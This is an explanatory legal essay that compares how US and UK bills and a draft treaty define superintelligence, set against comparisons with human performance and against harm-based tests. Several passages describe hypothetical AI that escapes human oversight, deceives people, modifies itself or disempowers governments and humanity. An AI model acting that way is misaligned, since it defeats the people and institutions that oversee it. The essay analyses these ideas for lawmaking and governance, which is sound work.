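# Drafting legal definitions of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

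## What a legal definition of superintelligence has to do

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive work. Since 2025, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed bills about it, and researchers have drafted a treaty. Some of these texts would ban superintelligence, while others would make developers seek approval or submit to testing as their systems grow more capable. Their drafters all have to turn an idea from philosophy and computer science into words that a company can obey and a court can apply.

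Superintelligence is usually discussed alongside two related ideas. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Automated AI research is AI research and engineering that AI systems largely carry out themselves, with little human direction. The two overlap, but a company can have one without the other. For example, a company could have AI systems run most of its experiments and produce only a cheaper image generator. That would be automated research but not recursive self-improvement, because the image generator would not help develop its successor.

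The ideas are much older than the bills. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one such activity, it could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

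Neither Good nor Bostrom wrote his definition for use in law. If a statute used either one, people would immediately dispute how much "greatly" means, how many domains a system can fail in and still count, and to whom those domains must be of interest. A definition can work well for a researcher and still be useless to a regulator. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes three reasons for wanting a definition: to build the technology, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it.

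### How a definition takes effect

A statutory definition has legal effect only through an operative clause, which bans something, requires a licence for it, orders someone to report it, or obliges a state to prevent it. The definition determines what that clause covers. It also limits the enforcing agency's authority, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes, so a regulator with power over "advanced AI" has no power over a system that doesn't meet the statute's definition of that term.

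How broad a legal definition can safely be depends on what the law uses it for. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now in chapter 119 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress defined AI, roughly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. That definition covers spam filters. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that put reporting duties on the developers of the largest models. President Trump used it in January 2025, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), to commission an action plan for American dominance in AI. Its breadth caused no trouble in either order, because Biden's had a separate size threshold for the reporting duty and nobody can be prosecuted under an action plan. If a law used the same definition to make building AI a crime, a good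 part of the software industry could face charges.

The effect of a vague definition, such as "AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive work", depends on the law that uses it. Under a reporting duty, a developer who is unsure whether a system qualifies files a report. If the system turns out to be ordinary, the developer and the regulator have lost a little time on paperwork. Under a licensing law, the unsure developer applies for a license, and the regulator decides whether the system qualifies. A wrong decision can delay a product for months or end it altogether, but the regulator has settled the question before anyone has broken the law.

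Under a criminal ban, a developer has nobody to ask what "most" means in the definition and has to guess. If the guess is wrong, a prosecutor has to persuade a jury of a different reading beyond reasonable doubt. Governments interpret treaties themselves, often with no court above them and with their own reasons to read the definition narrowly.

Bills now before Congress differ in what they would require of developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A loose definition of the covered models would therefore burden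 developers more under MONITOR than under FRONTIER, even if the wording were identical.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, addresses recursive self-improvement indirectly. It would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough, in effect, to ban fully automated AI research. If they are right, much of the argument would shift from the definition of recursive self-improvement to how much oversight the agency chooses to require.

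When a statute leaves a term undefined, courts in many jurisdictions fall back on its ordinary meaning, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that this may not match what experts mean by it. A statutory definition can leave the same problem if it uses "includes" instead of "means". "Superintelligence means X" normally limits the term to X, while "superintelligence includes X" adds X to whatever the word already covers, so the ordinary meaning still applies. That may be harmless for a settled word like "vehicle", but the meaning of "superintelligence" is far from settled, especially since September 2026.

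### Six tests

A definition is operable if a developer can apply it in advance and an enforcer can prove afterwards that a system meets it. It also has to cover the right systems, and keep covering them as the technology changes and developers adapt. These requirements lead to six questions to ask of any draft.

- Can a developer apply it before acting? A developer commits to training a model well before anyone can measure what the finished model does. A ban on *deploying* a system that outperforms humans at least gives the developer something to test. A ban on *developing* one demands a forecast.

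- Can an enforcer prove it? The evidence has to exist and the enforcer has to be able to get it. Invoices for chips and electricity sit in somebody's files. Whether a system could wipe out humanity is a harder thing to prove, since nobody can run the experiment.

- Does it reach the target? Missing systems that the legislature meant to reach is underinclusion. Suppose a law covers only AI that beats humans at *every* cognitive task. A system that writes software and designs pathogens better than any human team would escape it by losing to a ten-year-old at one kind of visual puzzle.

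- Does it spare everything else? The opposite fault is overbreadth, used here in the plain sense of covering systems or conduct that the law was not meant to touch. Chess programs have beaten every human for decades. A definition that rests on "superhuman performance" and forgets to require breadth makes them contraband.

- Does it survive new techniques? In the 1990s US export controls treated a computer as "high-performance" if it could manage 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, while the controls did less and less to keep computing power from US adversaries.

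- Does it resist evasion? New techniques would overtake a definition even if every developer were honest. Evasion is deliberate. If the law counts the operations in a training run, somebody will stop just short of the limit and carry on under another project name.

The export-control story is an example of what the Institute for Law & AI calls governance misspecification. The legislature picks a term as a stand-in for what it cares about, but the term fails to match it, either because the legislature misunderstood the technology at the start or because the technology changed. Waiting for better knowledge would not obviously solve this, because by the time anyone knows enough to choose the right category, the wrong one may already be in the statute book with an agency built around it.

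The tests also conflict with each other. A definition precise enough for a developer to apply with a calculator will probably miss something that matters, while broadening it to catch everything dangerous will also bring in things that are not. The right balance depends on the operative clause. A reporting duty can tolerate a definition that is too broad or somewhat vague, because needless reports impose little burden.

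When the wording of a criminal offense is in doubt, the usual remedy is to narrow it until it covers only clear cases. This is a problem for a ban on superintelligence, because its supporters tend to believe that a single system could be catastrophic. For them, the one system that a narrow definition misses may be the only one that matters. Such a ban therefore needs a more precise definition than a reporting duty does, with fewer gaps, and I know of no general way to achieve both.

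### Functional and technical definitions

A functional definition identifies a system by what it can do or cause. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 uses this kind of definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. A technical definition identifies a system by how developers build it or what goes into it. Biden's 2023 order used one for its reporting duty, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such operations are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

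Under a definition based on training compute, a developer can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against hardware records. But the count is only a proxy for the property the law is meant to address, and a more efficient training method can make it unreliable. A functional definition refers to that property directly, so a new training method does not make it obsolete. However, the property can be measured only after the system exists.

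The breadth of a functional definition depends on which function the drafter picks. The federal definition of AI, for example, is functional but covers almost everything.

Krafft and colleagues, cited in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, found that AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functionality, whereas policymakers prefer comparisons with human performance. The review recommends that regulation usually focus on capabilities or effects on society rather than technical pathways. This is sound advice for covering the intended systems, but it is less useful for drafting a ban that must apply before training begins, when there are no capabilities to assess.

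A drafter can also use both in sequence, with a computing threshold to determine which developers must test their systems and the test results to determine which of them must stop. If the threshold covers some harmless systems, their developers then face an unnecessary test rather than prosecution, though a dangerous system below the threshold still goes untested.

### "Super Intelligence" as the official word for AI

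In one week of September 2026, American politicians used "superintelligence" to mean two very different things. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. A day later, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call, which reported both events, said the term generally refers to AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence, the level at which AI could equal human reasoning. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) described the president as trying to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

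On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which made it policy to call AI "super intelligence". Legal drafting had little to do with the choice of name. Trump had asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

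The order tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. It does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. It also creates no new category of system. The order uses the 2020 definition of AI for super intelligence, so in executive branch documents the term covers ordinary AI systems such as spam filters.

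That may change, because the order also directs the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of super intelligence. The lawyer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), and Stanciuc both give the deadline as 60 days, which ran out on 28 November 2026. Nobody appears to have reported a submission by early December, but Kratsios could have sent the president a proposal that hasn't been published.

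If one does appear, it may not resemble Bostrom's idea at all. Wiley expects it to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, which was about economic growth, scientific discovery, model testing and the promotion of US technology. Those themes apply to AI policy as a whole and have little to do with defining a class of systems beyond human ability.

Government bodies are starting to use the new term. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, has announced that it is updating its communications to include it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That demand applies to the few companies at the frontier, but readers can't tell this from the "SI" in the body's name.

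An order about agency correspondence would not change the meaning of a bill that defines superintelligence, because a court applying a statute starts with the statute's own definition. The danger is in documents that use the word without defining it. If a contract or state law prohibited "super intelligence" without a definition, one party could argue for Bostrom's meaning and the other for the White House's. Dickey also warns organisations that they will have to manage two vocabularies, with "SI" in agency papers and "AI" in statutes, state laws and contracts. The two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others.

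A drafter can easily reduce the risk of confusion with Executive Order 14434 by writing "artificial superintelligence", avoiding the abbreviation "SI", defining the term expressly for the purposes of the Act, and stating that it does not take its meaning from the order. If Congress later enacts a broad definition of "super intelligence", that last statement could prevent a good deal of litigation.

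### The main drafts

Besides a UK bill that defines superintelligence by the harm a system could do, the main texts are these:

- 29 September 2025: Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would put advanced AI through a federal evaluation programme.
- November 2025: a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.
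- 23 September 2026: the Sanders-Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department issues safety rules.
- By 4 December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal evaluation regime.
- Week of 4 December 2026: Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would license advanced models.
- Week of 4 December 2026: the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

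## Defining superintelligence by comparison with human performance

Two US bills define superintelligence by comparing AI with people. Hawley and Blumenthal's came first, in September 2025. Sanders and Casar's followed a year later. It uses some of the same phrases but has fewer conditions and much heavier consequences.

### Three conditions in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics. The AI must enable a device or program to do all of the following:

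- operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time", with broad objectives and in open-ended environments;
- "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "most domains or tasks", among them decision-making, learning and adaptation;
- "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

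The definition requires all three conditions, so it excludes any system that fails one of them. A chess engine fails the second. A chatbot that passes every professional exam but stops after each answer fails the first, unless somebody can easily turn it into an agent.

The third condition is broader than it seems because the drafters qualified it with "potentially", "capacity" and "could plausibly". A system that has never changed its own code might still meet it. The reference to unprecedented risks is also ambiguous. The government might have to establish those risks separately, or the phrase might only be the drafters' comment on what such a capacity would mean.

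The definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 has little legal effect, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. The term matters only to an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which would help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent and propose ways of "preventing or managing" that, including nationalisation. If an official misread the definition, Congress would get a worse report, but nobody would go to prison. The duties on developers depend on a different term, "advanced artificial intelligence system", which covers anything trained with more than 10^26 operations. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but acknowledges that it would not by itself prevent superintelligence.

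### How the Sanders-Casar definition differs

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed a criminal ban in similar words in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their forthcoming bill. The ban would apply to a system that meets either of two tests. The first covers any system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems able to disempower humanity.

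The first limb doesn't require autonomy or self-modification, so the chatbot that stops after each answer, which is outside S. 2938, is inside this ban if it performs well enough. Changing "most" to "a broad range" also widens the ban, because "a broad range" has no minimum share, whereas "most" normally means more than half. Eight domains out of forty could be a broad range if they were as different as tax law and organic chemistry.

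What remains is close to a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level below superintelligence. Another U.S. Senate bill, S. 2604, defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

The sponsors described a narrower target on the same day. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human", capable of operating independently beyond human control. That wording sets a much higher bar and restores autonomy as a criterion.

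OpenAI released its Astra model that day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. A prosecutor could have used that remark as evidence that OpenAI had built a banned system under the summary's definition, but the remark would have proved very little under the definition in Sanders's post.

The bill, S. 5493, followed on 23 September and appears narrower than the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first part of the definition as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026) and Roll Call use "exceeds". If these paraphrases are accurate, the sponsors removed "match" and restored "most" within three weeks, but did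 not restore the other two conditions.

Self-modification appears in another part of the bill. Roll Call lists it among the "superintelligence precursor characteristics", along with the capacity to deceive humans. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen reports that a system with any one of the six listed traits would be illegal. Including self-modification therefore widens the prohibition in S. 5493, whereas it narrows the definition in S. 2938.

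### Which human?

"Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of the median adult, a working professional, the best living expert or an organisation. Neither S. 2938 nor the Sanders-Casar summary specifies which.

The choice of comparator largely determines when a ban would start to apply. Most adults can't read a contract closely or debug a program, so a system can beat the median adult at both and still be no more than a useful office tool. The ban would apply much later if the comparator were the best living expert, and later still if it were an organisation, which can hire that expert and give her a staff. The ban's supporters would probably think it had come too late if it applied only once a system could out-plan a ministry or a large company.

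*A Definition of AGI* (2025), a research paper, compares AI with a "well-educated adult". That is clearer than "human", though it doesn't specify whether the adult has studied the subject in question. Patent law has a more developed comparator. Courts ask whether an invention would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary practitioner whose abilities the parties prove with evidence about the field. An AI statute could likewise compare AI with an ordinary practitioner in each domain.

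A drafter also has to choose whether to compare a system with one person across all domains or with a specialist in each, because "smarter than any human" could mean either. Suppose a system is worse than lawyers at law and worse than doctors at medicine, but better than each group at the other's job. It would outperform any one lawyer or doctor in almost every domain, but it would not outperform the relevant specialist in any domain.

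### Which tasks, and who lists them?

The phrase "most domains" is unclear unless the domains are listed. *A Definition of AGI* takes ten from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human mental abilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, the paper adapts tests designed for people and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100%. Psychologists developed the theory to describe how people differ from one another, so it includes working memory but not persuasion or hacking. A legislature worried about loss of control might prefer a list that includes persuasion and hacking and leaves out working memory.

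A list drawn from occupations would give different results again, and it would leave unclear whether partly manual jobs count as cognitive. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also a problem because one domain can contain thousands of tasks, so a system might outperform humans in most domains but do worse than them on most tasks, or the reverse. The "or" lets a prosecutor choose whichever count better supports the case.

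The definition in S. 2938 is also ambiguous, because it refers to domains or tasks "including" decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour. If these are only examples, a system can fail at all three and still qualify through its performance in other domains or tasks. If all three are required, a model that retains nothing from one conversation to the next could fall outside the definition on the ground that it doesn't learn.

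### The terms of the contest

A system that only equals human performance meets a definition that says "match or exceed" but not one that says "exceed." This difference matters most around the time AI catches up with people, which is when a court is most likely to hear a case. Test results also have a margin of error, so the definition needs to say how close a score must be to count as a match. Otherwise a developer could argue that a system scoring one point below the human result does not match it.

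Comparisons with human performance also depend on time and cost. A machine may answer in a minute a question that takes an expert a day, or it may need a million dollars' worth of computing to do what the expert does for her salary. The word "capabilities" in S. 2938 suggests that price is irrelevant, but a developer could argue that a capability shouldn't count if nobody can afford to use it.

The result can also depend on the human's tools. A radiologist with an AI assistant may outperform the same assistant working alone. If a legal definition allows the human to use AI, the human standard rises each time AI improves, and AI may never exceed it.

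A system's performance also varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose an expert solves 40% of a set of problems and a system solves each one on 10% of its attempts. The system does much worse than the expert on an average run, but with ten independent attempts at each problem, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The best run is the fairer measure when answers are easy to check, as with code, because the user can discard the failures. If nobody can tell which of ten medical opinions is correct, the average run is fairer.

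### How easy is "easily modified"?

The clause on modification prevents a developer from evading the definition by training a system that meets it in full, disabling one function before release and separately selling the means to re-enable it. However, neither S. 2938 nor the summary limits how much effort the modification may take.

The easiest way to modify a model is to give it a new instruction. Connecting it to tools and a program that keeps it running is harder. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, is harder still and may take a weekend or several months. The company that built the model can do all of these easily, but a customer without access to the model's internal parameters may be able to do only the first two.

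The clause could also make a developer liable for something that nobody knew. If a hobbyist found an easy technique for bringing a model up to the prohibited level six months after its release, the model could "easily be modified" all along, even though its developer had tested it carefully and found nothing. Under a reporting law, the developer's report would be late, but a ban would suddenly make a lawful product illegal, and the developer's defence would depend on what the prosecution had to prove about the developer's knowledge.

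The clause has a wider effect in the Sanders-Casar summary than in S. 2938. S. 2938 requires the modified system to show all three characteristics, while the summary requires only human-level performance across a broad range, so its ban could cover a weaker model that would reach that level with a little more training. A drafter could narrow the clause by specifying who makes the change and with what resources, such as a skilled engineer using publicly known methods and no more than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. The 1% figure is only an example, but a developer could test a model against a limit of this kind.

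### One system in ten domains

In this invented example, a legislature has listed ten domains, and an AI system beats the median adult in nine of them, professionals in six and the best living expert in two. An organisation could employ the best expert, so the system beats organisations in two at most. The table shows whether the system counts as superintelligent under each definition. "Most" means more than half, and the final column is based on Stan's description of the introduced bill.

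| Compared with | Domains won | S. 2938, if the system lacks autonomy or self-modification | S. 2938, if it has both | Sanders-Casar summary | Sanders-Casar bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Professionals | 6 | No | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| Best expert | 2 | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Organisation | 2 at most | No | No | Probably not | No |

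The verdicts in the first S. 2938 column apply if nobody can easily add what the system lacks. If an engineer could add it in an afternoon, the verdicts in the next column apply instead.

Small changes to the rules can reverse several of these conclusions. If the system also tied with the best expert in four more domains, it would match or exceed the best expert in six of the ten. That would meet the performance condition in S. 2938 and very likely the one in the summary. The introduced bill would still not cover the system on that comparison, because it would exceed the best expert in only two domains.

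The list of domains matters just as much. Suppose officials merge three of the six domains in which the system beats professionals, perhaps reading, writing and general knowledge, into one called "literacy". The system then beats professionals in only four of the eight remaining domains, which is half rather than most. On the professional reading, the unchanged system would now be legal under the introduced bill's first limb.

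### Whether existing systems already qualify

Whether today's systems meet the wider wording depends heavily on the choices above. A diagnostic system that beat generalist physicians on difficult cases would exceed the ordinary professional in that domain, but it may still lose to the best expert, because a specialist might do much better on cases in her own field.

It is also hard to prove how a system compares with the best experts. If its answer to a research problem differs from an expert's, the expert may be wrong, and an enforcer will need someone qualified to judge which answer is correct.

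Both bills require a single system to have the necessary breadth, so a prosecutor could not combine the results of a diagnostic tool with those of a separate legal tool. But a developer may be able to connect a general-purpose model to medical records or legal databases easily, and the phrase "easily modified" would then help the prosecutor show breadth. If Brockman was right that Astra could qualify as AGI, and the comparator is the median adult, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the model falls outside the summary's wording. If the comparator is a professional, the prosecution would need test results from many domains. The introduced bill gives developers a better defence, especially if "human" means the best expert in each field. Schlangen's argument in Reason that the bill already covers today's AI relies on the precursor traits, so it would hold even if every system failed the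 human comparison.

### The case for comparing AI with people

The best reason to keep the human comparison is that it describes what people fear. In an interview with Cappelletti, Sanders asked whether anyone really wants a superintelligence that, once "smarter than human beings", could act independently of human control. Relative ability matters because human control depends on somebody being able to understand what a system is doing and outmanoeuvre it if necessary. Like other functional definitions, the comparison also still applies when AI techniques change. Jurors have some idea of what it means for a machine to be better than a doctor at diagnosis, but probably not of what 10^26 operations means.

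One objection is that broad ability can be a poor measure of danger. A system that is superhuman at hacking but mediocre at everything else does not meet the definition, while one that is slightly better than most office workers at most office work may meet it and pose little threat except to their jobs. The problem is not only theoretical, because current AI has uneven abilities, which the Center for AI Safety newsletter calls a "jagged" profile. S. 2938 partly addresses the office-work case with its conditions on autonomy and self-modification, but it does not cover the hacking system, which would need a separate rule.

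A statutory standard based on human performance could also shift over time if courts or officials kept revising the list of domains, or if the humans used for comparison gained better AI tools each year. *A Definition of AGI* similarly calls AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", because people change the criteria as machines master tasks that once seemed to require human intellect.

A drafter can remove much of this uncertainty by specifying the human comparator in the text. The definition could refer to the median practitioner in each listed field, working for a stated amount of time with the non-AI tools in common use on the date of enactment. Developers would then know whose performance their system must exceed to meet the definition, although measuring that performance would take work and funding.

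## Defining superintelligence by the harm a system could do

A drafter who doesn't want to choose which humans to compare a system with can define superintelligence by the harm the system could do. Under this approach, a system is superintelligent if it could defeat the people whose job is to stop it, regardless of how it compares with doctors or lawyers. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill has the most developed definition of this kind. The Sanders-Casar bill and an amendment to a British cyber security bill have shorter ones.

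### The UK bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with supporting the work. ControlAI released the text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to the Commons the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support, Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

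The government had already declined to back it. In November 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower national-security measures.

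Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but his is not among them. Nobody appears to have announced a new date by early December.

The September wording of the central definition is almost identical to that in ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The September version quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". This may be a copying error, and it would make no legal difference because the singular in a British statute normally includes the plural.

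Other clauses may have changed more. The May draft contains errors that ControlAI would have wanted to fix. For example, it sets a penalty for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9). Parliament may not hold an official full text because, according to Parallel Parliament, an MP can introduce such a bill with only a title and a summary.

The May draft has 42 clauses in six Parts:

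- Part 1 states the bill's purposes and defines its terms.
- Part 2 bans the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence.
- Part 3 restricts precursors, the resources, skills and research that lead towards it.
- Part 4 contains the penalties, along with powers to inspect companies, test their systems and order them to stop work.
- Part 5 requires the government to seek a worldwide ban and to prepare plans for an emergency.
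- Part 6 gives the Home Secretary responsibility for the Act and limits the offences to activities in the UK.

### Clause 2: "AI system"

Clause 2 defines an AI system as one "capable of adapting its behaviour" in response to inputs or a changing environment "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". The second phrase excludes most ordinary software. A thermostat adapts to the temperature, but an engineer specified exactly how. In evidence to MPs on the cyber security bill, the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) similarly contrasted traditional software, which follows explicit logic, with machine learning, where behaviour emerges from training.

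A spam filter that learned from examples is therefore an AI system under clause 2. This breadth causes few problems because the ban applies only to systems that also meet clause 3.

Developers are more likely to argue about "fully specified". A model's parameters usually stop changing once training ends, and a developer could say that the parameters specify everything the model will do. I think this argument should fail, because nobody chose the parameters individually or could predict the model's behaviour by reading them. However, a dangerous program made entirely of hand-written rules might fall outside the definition.

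### Clause 3: "artificial superintelligence system"

Under clause 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage" to the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they carry out their functions. Those authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and police forces. The clause doesn't mention intelligence, breadth or human performance.

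Clause 3 sets no probability or conditions for "can", and it has no equivalent of the "easily modified" wording in the US texts. A developer that trained a crucial skill out of a model could argue that the model can no longer do the damage, even if a weekend of further training would restore the skill.

The bill does not define "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". Exposing the names of British agents would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether the collapse of a large bank would.

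The phrase "because of its capabilities" ties the damage to the defeat of the authorities. An AI design tool that let an amateur make a pandemic virus may therefore fall outside the clause. The damage could be enormous, but it would come from the virus rather than from the tool's ability to defeat the authorities. The phrase also makes a system's intentions irrelevant. A perfectly obedient system would still count if it had the capabilities, and because the ban binds the Crown, the Ministry of Defence couldn't build one either.

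The five verbs are alternatives, so the easiest one to satisfy sets the threshold. Neutralising the army would take extraordinary power, but burglars circumvent the police without AI. The definition therefore relies mainly on the words "serious damage" to exclude ordinary systems.

It is unclear how many of the "relevant human authorities" the system must be able to defeat. The four are joined by "and", so a defendant could argue that it must be able to defeat all of them. A court would probably find any one sufficient, because otherwise a system that could overcome the army and the intelligence services would fall outside the definition if the police could still stop it.

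The list omits Parliament, the courts and the devolved governments. It also omits the developer's staff, who would probably be the first to try to switch the system off. A system that could escape its developer but not defeat the state would therefore not meet clause 3.

### Two shorter versions

Before the bill, Sobel had proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" means a system must be able to do all three, and "autonomously" excludes a tool that does damage only when a person directs it.

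Clause 3 has neither limit, so the bill, which would create serious crimes, has a looser definition than the amendment, which would create only an emergency power. It would make more sense for the bill to have the tighter definition.

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, uses almost the same phrases as the amendment. He attributes the threat to national security and international stability to AI that is "vastly more capable than humans across every domain", whereas the amendment includes the consequences without the comparison with humans.

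The Sanders-Casar summary includes a human-performance test, but Sanders and Casar would also ban AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This wording would not cover an AI adviser that could plan a coup but had no means of carrying it out. Disempowering humanity is also a much higher threshold than damaging British security, and few systems short of superintelligence would meet it.

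The summary then adds that disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". If a court treated undermining one government as an example of disempowering humanity, rather than as a step towards it, much less capable systems could meet the definition, since people have undermined governments by leaking emails.

The introduced bill may be narrower on this point. Roll Call describes it as covering AI capable of destroying humanity. If that paraphrase is exact, the bill would leave out a system that could seize power while keeping everyone alive. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office stated a much broader aim of banning systems that humanity "cannot fully control". That wording would cover a chatbot that users can trick into breaking its rules, even though such a chatbot can't seize power.

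### What the approach gets right

A definition based on harm is closer to what worries supporters of a ban. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel calls superintelligence "a threat actor in its own right". If that is the danger, a system's ability to pass a law exam matters little to the definition.

The approach also excludes specialist systems that are harmless. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko cited Google DeepMind's view that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman in its narrow field. Clause 3 excludes AlphaFold without requiring a superintelligence to be capable across many fields, because predicting protein shapes does not enable a system to evade MI5.

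Like other functional definitions, clause 3 would also survive a change in AI techniques, as long as the new systems still met clause 2.

### What "can" leaves open

British criminal law already defines some dangerous objects by what they can do. Under the Firearms Act 1968, as amended in 2017, a lethal barrelled weapon is one that can discharge a missile with more than one joule of energy at the muzzle. A technician fires the gun on a range and measures the energy, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that it would kill anyone. Clause 3 sets no such measurable threshold, and nobody can build a test environment that contains the British state.

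The definition doesn't specify the test conditions either. A model can do far more with an internet connection, a bank account and thousands of copies of itself than on one sealed server. Human help also matters, and clause 5(4) addresses it for precursor skills. A system has such a skill "independently" if people's involvement is nominal, consists of providing resources or following the system's directions, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control. Clause 3 doesn't use that word, so a court might infer that the omission was deliberate and that a system can qualify even if people do much of the work.

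On a literal reading of clause 3, a narrow hacking tool can count as a superintelligence. Suppose a criminal gang has a model that is excellent at breaking into networks and poor at almost everything else. The gang chooses the targets and uses the model to break into a database of intelligence informants. The model meets the definition because its ability to circumvent the authorities' defences led to serious damage to national security.

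The model's developer could reply that the gang caused the damage. English criminal law usually treats a person's free and informed decision as breaking the chain of causation, but it's unclear whether a court would apply that rule to what a machine "can cause". Adding "independently" to clause 3, with the meaning it has in clause 5(4), would settle the point in the developer's favour. Some supporters of the bill might want to ban such a model too, but a separate offence for hacking tools would be a clearer way to do it.

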